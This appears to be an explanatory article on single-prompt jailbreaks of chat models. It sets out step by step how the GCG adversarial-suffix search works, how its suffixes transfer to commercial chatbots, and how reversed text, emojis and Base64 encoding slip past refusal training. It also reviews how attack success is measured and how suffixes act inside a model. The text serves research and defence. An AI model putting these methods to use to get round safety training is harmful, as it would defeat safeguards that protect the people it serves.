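# Jailbreaking language models with a single prompt: GCG suffixes, reversed text and emojis

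## What a jailbreak is and why safety training leaves room for one

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and users have looked for ways around that training since ChatGPT came out. Some jailbreaks take a long conversation, but others need only one prompt. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm from 2023, searches for a string of odd-looking text to add after the request. FlipAttack, from 2024, writes the request backwards and asks the model to restore it and answer. Other attacks replace words with emojis or put emojis between them.

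*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) adds the condition that the answer must be on topic. If an altered request avoids a refusal but the model then talks about something else, the attack has failed.

### How a chat model produces an answer

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. "Bread" might be one token and "sourdough" two or three. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token.

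The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, write it like this for a prompt of *n* tokens and an answer of *H* tokens:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Every token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. So the first few words of an answer affect everything that follows, and the procedure has no step for deleting them.

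Chat software places the user's message in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the model's answer begins. If someone types "Give me a recipe for bread", the model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a marker that opens the user's turn, the request (the only part the user controls), and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

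Developers apply the same template during safety training, and the refusal behaviour seems to become partly attached to it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally at each token. It reports that the signal separating harmful from harmless content is far clearer at the markers that open the assistant's turn than at the words of the answer. The attachment can be fragile. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), a single extra character at the end of the template could get around the refusal training in most of the eight open models tested.

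### How safety training makes refusal the likely opening

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it unpleasant. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model is then usually fine-tuned, first by imitating answers that people wrote and then by learning from comparisons of better and worse answers. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the likely answer to such a request but leaves most of the knowledge from pretraining in place.

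Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The trained and base models differed greatly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

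The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. An apology followed by a refusal is common in human writing, so the base model had already learned to continue that pattern. When they instead supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

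The training data help to explain this. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because it would be unnatural to write half a harmful answer and then decline. A model that usually opens with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Developers have since changed their methods, so the 2024 result may not describe every current model. Qi and colleagues themselves trained models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, which often made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes training for GPT-5 that multiplies a safety score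 for the finished answer by a helpfulness score. An unsafe answer earns zero however helpful it is, and a safe answer doesn't have to open with "I'm sorry".

### Two causes of failure

Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit two faults in training, and tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of spring 2023.

One weakness of safety training is known as competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these into conflict. For example, a model might be trained to refuse requests for bread recipes. A user asks for one and adds that the answer must begin with a cheerful yes. The model follows the added instruction because it looks harmless and training discourages refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is unlikely to follow a cheerful yes, so the model goes on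 to give the recipe.

An attack of this kind worked on GPT-4 for seven of 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When Wei and colleagues changed the required opening to "Hello!", it worked for two, and the unaltered prompts worked for one. Another attack, which forbade the usual wording of refusals, worked for eight prompts, but for none when its rules were inverted to encourage apology. These counts are small, and the required-opening attack failed completely on Claude v1.3. Still, the inverted rules are a good control because they removed the pressure against refusing without changing the prompt's length or oddity.

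Mismatched generalization, the other fault, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can learn a code or a rare language from the internet without ever seeing a refusal in it. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and told the models to answer in Base64 too. GPT-4 complied with 11 of the 32 prompts and Claude v1.3 with 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, could not read the code, so it complied with one prompt and gave unclear answers to 29.

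Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, regardless of model size, and mismatched generalization may get worse as models learn to read more kinds of text. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a request written in it. Their evidence was indirect because they could not inspect the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude.

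FlipAttack and the use of emojis in place of words rely mainly on mismatched generalization, because the model can work out the request but the request no longer resembles the ones it learned to refuse. GCG mainly exploits competing objectives, because it searches for a string that makes the model likely to open with agreement and then relies on the model to continue plausibly from there. Peláez-González and colleagues instead classify GCG under a third cause, lack of robustness, which is the tendency of neural networks to react sharply to small changes that a person would ignore. The two accounts are compatible, because lack of robustness lets a meaningless string change the model's opening words, and competing objectives explain why that change is enough for the jailbreak to work.

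### What the attacker can see, and how far an attack carries

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output probabilities. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the response, as any user of a commercial chatbot does, but that is enough to try reversed sentences or inserted emojis. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by which kind of access they need, listing GCG as white-box and prompt rewriting as black-box.

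White-box methods matter to the owners of closed models because an attack can work on requests and models other than those it was made for. Universality is the number of different requests on which one suffix works. Zou and colleagues measured it by building a suffix on one set of requests and testing it on another. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was built against. This lets an attacker run a search on an open model and paste the result into a closed one.

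### Counting successes

Researchers summarise an attack by its attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{requests with at least one answer judged harmful}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

Both "at least one" and "judged" can be interpreted in many ways. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a person.

Suppose a user sends the request in reversed letters to the model that refuses bread recipes, and the model replies, "Your message reads: how do I bake a loaf of bread?" A refusal-word list counts this as a success because the reply contains no phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A judge that reads the whole answer counts it as a failure because it contains no ingredients or instructions. The list can also count a complete recipe as a refusal if the recipe contains a listed phrase, as in "I'm sorry your last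 loaf came out flat. Mix 500 grams of flour with..."

This happens in real tests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a list of refusal words, but 2.7% when scored by a language model that judged how specific and convincing each answer was. They read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. GCG's rates on the three models also fell, but less sharply, from 34%, 90% and 74% with the word list to 18%, 34% and 28% with the language-model judge. A trained classifier never gave a higher rate than the word list, but its rates were sometimes above and sometimes below the language-model judge's. It gave 62.7% to the translation attack and zero to an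 attack built on science-fiction stories, which the language-model judge put at 37.3%.

Which judge is closest to a human reader? Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 answers on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Refusal-word matching overshot the human ratings by 0.484 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human one (−0.394). So a high rate from a word list is close to worthless as evidence of harm. Their own judge, a language model with a scoring guide, was off by 0.012. It scores an answer as

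$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two run from 0 to 1.

Making more tries can inflate a success rate just as badly. If each try has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is $1-0.99^K$, or about 60% for 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the plain requests, with no jailbreak, 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The success rate had been 0% under every judge with one try per request, but with 100 tries it was 100% under the word list and 50% under the language-model judge.

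Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the number of tokens the model generates can shift a success rate measured by word matching by up to 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates support a claim about which attack or model is better only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judges measure them validly. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

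Three sets of test requests recur in this research. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench for the GCG paper, with about 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings. Souly and colleagues criticise it for containing near-duplicates. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images, and relies mainly on a trained classifier to evaluate responses. StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden questions in six categories, chosen so that a rater can check whether an answer is useful.

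### Perplexity

One more measure comes straight from the next-token probabilities. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a model, and Yi and colleagues list it among the features that defenders use to detect adversarial prompts. For a text of *n* tokens it is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

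Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The dog barked loudly" the probabilities 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logs are 1.386, 2.079, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.386. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which is 4 here. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a stray word fragment with a probability of 0.0001 replaces "loudly", the perplexity rises to about 28. A GCG suffix may consist of twenty tokens like that fragment.

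## The GCG algorithm and the 2023 experiments

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. In June 2023 Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and others reported that automatic search had failed to find a reliable text-based attack on chat models. A month later Zou and colleagues described an automatic method that worked.

GCG adds a suffix to the request without changing the request itself. The suffix is usually 20 tokens long and starts as filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. The algorithm then changes one token at a time for several hundred steps, looking each time for the change that most increases the probability of a compliant answer. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that every part of this method already existed in some form, and they credit the result to the combination.

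### What the search tries to make likely

A search for a suffix needs a number to minimize. Zou and colleagues decided against writing out a complete harmful answer and searching for a suffix that makes the model produce it. A request has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker wrote may be unlikely for that model. A suffix built around one answer is also of little use for any other request.

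They targeted the opening of the answer instead. Take the model from the previous section that refuses to give bread recipes. The target would be "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", and the search ignores whatever follows. If the model gets that far, it will probably carry on with the recipe, for the reasons that make competing objectives a weakness. The number to push down, called the loss, is the negative log probability of the target opening:

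$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the chat template and the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the target opening of *H* tokens. The search may change only the suffix tokens. A target with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, one with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 100% has a loss of zero. The probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token.

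The target repeats the request after "Sure" to keep the search on topic. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix could make it likely by cancelling the request. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that says "Nevermind, tell me a joke". The model would begin with "Sure" and then tell a joke, but it would be much less likely to begin with "Sure, here is a recipe for bread".

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss of individual target tokens during GCG runs and found that the first token was the main obstacle. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. But when Liu and colleagues tuned suffixes for the first token alone, the suffixes got past the refusal but did not elicit the requested content.

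### How a gradient can rank words

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, a chat model made by training Meta's Llama on conversations with ChatGPT. Both have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible 20-token suffixes. Even changing one token allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possibilities, which is far too many to test at every step.

An attacker can use the gradient directly on an image by making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever lowers the loss. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no token partway between "bread" and "toast".

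GCG gets around this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model's first operation turns this vector into an embedding, the list of numbers it computes with. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, looking up a token's embedding gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by a matrix. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so the program can compute how the loss would change if the entry for "toast" rose slightly above zero, even though no real text corresponds to such a vector.

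Write $g_w$ for the gradient entry of token *w* at some position, and $g_{\text{old}}$ for the entry of the token that is there now. The estimated loss after a swap is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}+g_w-g_{\text{old}}$$

All candidates for a position replace the same old token, so those with the most negative $g_w$ are the most promising. One backward pass gives $g_w$ for all 32,000 tokens at all 20 positions.

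### One step of the search

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Make 512 copies of the current suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
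4. Run the model on all 512 copies, compute the exact loss of each, and keep the copy with the lowest loss.

In GCG's name, "greedy" means that the algorithm takes the best change available at each step without planning ahead, and a "coordinate" is a token position.

The fourth step takes nearly all the computing time, and it is needed because the gradient gives a poor estimate of a swap's effect. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on a related search problem, points out that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to the starting point. HotFlip, an earlier method, made the swap that the gradient ranked first, whereas GCG tests a sample of the top-ranked swaps.

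Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks swaps on the harmless task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They generated swaps with GCG's method and noted the gradient rank of each one that helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, so a high rank barely raised the chance of an improvement, though the large improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. When they proposed swaps without using the gradient, they found many good ones that the gradient had ranked near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The noise may be different when the goal is to get past a refusal, but Zou and colleagues also call their gradients "highly noisy".

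### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "sun", "tin" and "owl", and the suffix has two positions, so there are nine possible suffixes. The losses below are invented, and the target is again "Sure, here is a recipe for bread".

| First token | Second: sun | Second: tin | Second: owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| tin | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| owl | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

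The search cannot see this table. It starts at "tin tin", with a loss of 2.4, which means that the target opening has a probability of about 9%. Say the gradient gives these estimates for the four possible swaps:

| Swap | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| First token to sun | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| First token to owl | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Second token to sun | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Second token to owl | −0.3 | −0.4 |

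Suppose the shortlist has only one token per position, "owl" for the first and "sun" for the second. The program runs the model on both suffixes and gets a loss of 2.7 for "owl tin" and 1.2 for "tin sun". It keeps "tin sun", and the probability of the target rises to 30%. HotFlip would have chosen "owl tin", because that swap had the best estimate, and the loss would have increased.

The program then computes a new gradient, because the old one applied to the old suffix. Suppose it shortlists "owl" for both positions. The exact losses are 0.7 for "owl sun" and 2.0 for "tin owl", so the program switches to "owl sun", which gives the target a probability of 50%.

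The search is now stuck, because each of the four suffixes that differ from "owl sun" by one token has a higher loss. The best suffix in the table, "sun owl", has a loss of 0.3, but it differs from "owl sun" in both tokens. GCG as published moves to the best of its tested copies even if that copy is worse than the current suffix, so it may escape. This also means the last suffix may not be the best, so the one worth keeping is the one with the lowest loss over the whole run.

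Traps like this are common in real searches. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text on their harmless task, so the runs differed only in the random choice of swaps. The gap between the best and worst runs was typically a fifth of the strongest activation they knew of for that feature.

At full scale the shortlist has 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests 512 of them. A 500-step run therefore needs 256,000 exact evaluations for one request on one model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give a figure of 513,000 evaluations for a search over two models, which matches 256,000 per model plus one gradient computation per model at each step. They estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. *On the Safety of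 Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that one 500-step run took about 12 hours on two high-end A100 graphics processors. That is well within the means of a university lab or a patient individual with rented hardware.

### The difference from AutoPrompt

GCG's closest ancestor, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), was designed to find out what a language model had learned from pretraining alone, rather than to jailbreak it. It turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions and searched for extra words that helped the model fill the blank correctly. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best words it found for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. With those words, the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt the researchers wrote themselves.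 This was good evidence, three years before GCG, that strings meaningless to people can steer a model better than plain English.

Like GCG, AutoPrompt shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them exactly. But at each step AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position, chosen in advance, while GCG tests replacements across all positions.

In the example above, suppose AutoPrompt picks the first position. With two tests, it would try "sun tin" and "owl tin" and get losses of 2.5 and 2.7, neither of which is an improvement. GCG used its two tests on different positions and found the useful swap, which was in the second position. With 20 positions and 512 tests per step, GCG tries an average of about 26 swaps at each position.

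Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change". They ran both methods for 500 steps, with the same number of tests per step and the same shortlist length, so the differences in the results below come from where each method searched and from chance.

### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues searched with 25 requests at once. Each request had its own target opening, and the loss of a suffix was the sum of its losses on all 25. They also summed the gradients before making the shortlist, first scaling each one down to a length of at most 1 because a single request with a steep gradient could otherwise dominate the sum.

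The search starts with one request and adds the second when the suffix works on the first, then the third when it works on both, and so on. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with all 25 requests. It also saves time, since the program has to run every candidate suffix on every request added so far.

Models can be added the same way, by including the losses and gradients from a second model in the same sums. The models must share a tokenizer, because otherwise entry 5,000 in one gradient and entry 5,000 in the other would refer to different tokens. The Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters meet this condition, as do the Guanaco models, which also derive from Llama. The finished suffix is plain text, though, so anyone can paste it into a model with a different tokenizer.

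Some GCG suffixes are partly readable. Part of one read like a garbled instruction to repeat the request with "Sure" in front, which is close to the output the loss rewards. Zou and colleagues had the impression that suffixes built on several requests and models were more likely to contain readable parts, but they did not measure this.

### Results on the models used for the search

The first experiments attacked the same model that supplied the gradients, and they used both the strings and the instructions in AdvBench.

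In the harder test, the model had to output a given harmful string word for word. The strings were 16 tokens long on average, and the search controlled the entire user message. The other tests used harmful requests and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Test | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG |
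|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| A separate suffix for each request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to build it | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

The exact-string test is the cleanest evidence in the paper, because checking for an exact match needs no judge. Zou and colleagues also tried PEZ and GBDA, which optimise a continuous stand-in for the text and then convert it into tokens. Neither produced an exact match. The continuous version is easy to optimise, but the result usually doesn't correspond to actual tokens.

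GCG loses its advantage over AutoPrompt on Vicuna when the task is only to get the model to comply, because both methods jailbreak this weakly defended model almost every time. GCG does much better than AutoPrompt on Llama-2, which had much more thorough safety training.

On Llama-2, suffixes built for a single request worked 56% of the time, while one suffix built on 25 requests worked on 84% of requests not used to build it. This is surprising because one would expect a tailored suffix to do better. Luck may explain part of the difference, since the 56% averages over 100 separate searches, good and bad, while the 84% describes one suffix from one search.

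A replication by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, supports that reading. They used the same settings but ran the search three times per model. On 100 new requests, their best suffix for Vicuna reached 93.3%, close to the original, and the average of the three was 75.8%. For Llama-2, the best reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. They attribute the difference from the original to the random choice of the 25 requests. A good run can achieve 84% on Llama-2, but an attacker who runs the search once should expect less.

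Some of these results also depend on how success was judged. Zou and colleagues write that deciding whether an answer complies may take human judgment, but Meade and colleagues describe the original metric as a list of refusal phrases and used the same list in their replication. With such lists, many useless answers count as successes, as explained in the previous section. This affects the bottom three rows of the table but not the first.

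### Transfer to commercial chatbots

The paper became famous for its results on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They built two suffixes on the two Vicuna models and a third on the Vicunas and two Guanaco models, each with the same 25 requests. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
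|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

(The running text of the paper puts GPT-3.5 at 87.9% and GPT-4 at 53.6%, which does not match its own table.)

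A suffix built on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5, raising the attack success rate from 1.8% to 47.4%. A plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" raised it far less. Claude 2's rate barely changed, reaching 2.1%, or about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that the Claude chat interface ran a content filter before the request reached the model, so the 2.1% figure may not measure the model alone.

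The numbers people usually quote come from the ensemble row. For each request, the researchers tried the three short suffixes and the long joined one, and counted a success if any of the four worked. This fairly represents an attacker, who can paste in four suffixes as easily as one, but it is a poor measure of how well a single suffix transfers. No single suffix succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, which complied with 8% without any attack.

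Three of the four suffixes have known success rates on GPT-4: 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes had been independent, at least one of the three would have worked on 65% of requests. Trying all four worked on only 46.9%, so the suffixes must have tended to succeed and fail on the same requests. Joining them into one longer suffix raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer message and asked what the user meant.

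The GPT and Claude models answered each prompt once, with the randomness turned off, while PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, answered eight times at a high temperature. An attack on PaLM-2 counted as a success if any of the eight answers was harmful. With four suffixes, that makes up to 32 chances per request. If all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, a 5.4% chance of a harmful answer per try would be enough to produce the 36.1% in the table for a single suffix. Plain requests still scored zero on PaLM-2, so the suffixes had a real effect, but its 66% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 46.9%.

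### Too much optimisation hurts transfer

The researchers also tracked transfer during the search that used all four open models. In the first half of the run, the loss on those models fell steeply and the success rate on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss fell only slightly and the success rate on the commercial models dropped.

This is overfitting, as when a student memorises the practice exam. The easiest improvements, early in the search, may exploit something that many models have in common, while later ones may depend on quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco. Zou and colleagues chose the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so their transfer rates are probably not the highest the method could have reached. But an attacker cannot tell from the loss when to stop. Finding out would take test queries to the target model, which its owner might notice.

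### Did the attack transfer because Vicuna copies ChatGPT?

GPT-3.5 was by far the easiest commercial target, and Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and researchers already knew from image classifiers that attacks transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. The high rate on GPT-3.5 might therefore be a poor guide to how the attack works on unrelated models, and Claude 2's low rate might only reflect that nobody had used a copy of Claude for the search. Zou and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed making distilled versions of other models to find out.

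Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a test of this kind on open models. They used three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two families, such as Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B. In each pair they trained one model, the student, on the answers of the other, the teacher, to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. They built GCG suffixes on the student before and after this training and tried them on the teacher. In all three pairs, the suffixes built after training transferred better.

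The students never saw how their teachers handled a harmful request, so they cannot have copied gaps in the teachers' refusals. Angell and colleagues conclude that the suffixes exploit the way a model represents text in general, which a student picks up from harmless answers. Their search differed from the original in using a complete harmful answer as the target, but the experiment still makes the distillation explanation for GPT-3.5 more believable. It also means that keeping the weights secret protects a model less than one might hope, since anyone who can buy its answers to ordinary questions can train a substitute model on them.

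Distillation cannot fully explain why the suffixes transfer, however, because they sometimes worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, which had no known part in training Vicuna.

### Later tests of transfer

Other groups soon found that suffixes transferred unevenly between models. Jain and colleagues built suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B and measured success rates of 79% and 96% on those two. On three open models not used in the search, the rates were 70% for Falcon, 12% for MPT and 4% for ChatGLM. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* likewise reports a sharp drop in success when suffixes from Vicuna were tried on other models.

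Meade and colleagues made the most direct challenge. They rebuilt suffixes on three of the original combinations of models, three times each, and tried them on 13 open models. They replaced the list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, and subtracted the rate at which each model complied without a suffix. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Google's Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not reliably work even on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat. On the commercial models, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4, and they caution that OpenAI may have patched its models by then.

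Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were easier to break. Meade and colleagues made one by training the base version of Llama-2 on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. It refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the chat model, but GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search. Vicuna, Guanaco and many of the other open chat models available in mid-2023 had also learned to refuse this way. The original finding that suffixes transfer widely among open models was therefore partly due to which models were available to test.

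Meade and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that transfer is impossible. Three suffixes per combination is also a small sample when the runs vary so much. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger one. The group, which includes Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the GCG paper, ran the search 100 times for each of 100 requests on four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters in 98.65% of the cases they checked.

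Some requests were vulnerable to many different suffixes. Some suffixes also worked on many requests, and a suffix could succeed on other requests even if it failed on the one it was made for. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix for one would work on the other. Suffixes also transferred unevenly between models. Those from Llama 3.2, the hardest of the four models to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama.

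Only a minority of GCG suffixes are universal, so the word is misleading for a typical one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces the difference between universal suffixes and the rest to how strongly a suffix influences the last tokens of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer.

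## Inside the model: how a suffix suppresses refusal

A GCG suffix changes the model's answer even though the request stays readable. Researchers can record and alter every number that an open model computes, so they can look for where the suffix takes effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for a large set of suffixes. They also wanted to know why some suffixes work on many requests and others on almost none.

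Researchers made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single harmful behaviour. They then paired every suffix with 741 instructions, which gave 889,200 combinations. Most suffixes worked on at least 15 instructions (more than 2%), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

### What attention does

A chat model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to the hidden state at every token. At the start, the hidden state reflects only the token itself. Attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens. For example, in "The loaf was burnt, so I threw it away", attention adds information about the loaf to the hidden state at "it".

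Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. For a given token *i*, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it, and the weights add up to 1. The head also converts each token's hidden state into a vector $v_j$, the information that token *j* has to offer. It then adds these vectors up in proportion to the weights:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token *j* receives from token *i*. The layer combines the results from all the heads into the attention output and adds it to the hidden state at token *i*. The model's other operations work on one token at a time, so information can move between tokens only through attention.

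The last few tokens of the prompt are important because the model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the final one. The suffix sits at the end of the user's message, followed by the chat-template tokens that open the assistant's turn. These template tokens are the same in every chat, so any information about the user's request in their hidden states must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

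### Blocking and copying

To test whether suffixes work through the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues took successful attacks and stopped those tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, even though the template tokens could still attend to the request and the answer tokens could still attend directly to the suffix.

When the researchers started the answer with an affirmation and blocked the same route, most attacks still failed. They were checking whether the suffix uses this route only to produce a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for bread", which GCG's loss rewards, with the rest of the answer following by itself. The failures suggest that the information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens must do more than select the opening words. It can continue to have an effect because every later token of the answer can draw on the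 template tokens.

They also ran the test in the other direction, using 300 pairs of runs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then worked.

Both tests change the model's computation and observe the effect on its answer, so they are evidence about causes. Blocking shows that these attacks depend on the route from the suffix to the template tokens. Copying shows that the attention output at a handful of positions is usually enough to turn a refusal into compliance. But the copied output also contains information that attention gathered from the request and the rest of the prompt, so the copying test alone does not isolate the suffix's effect.

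### The dominance score

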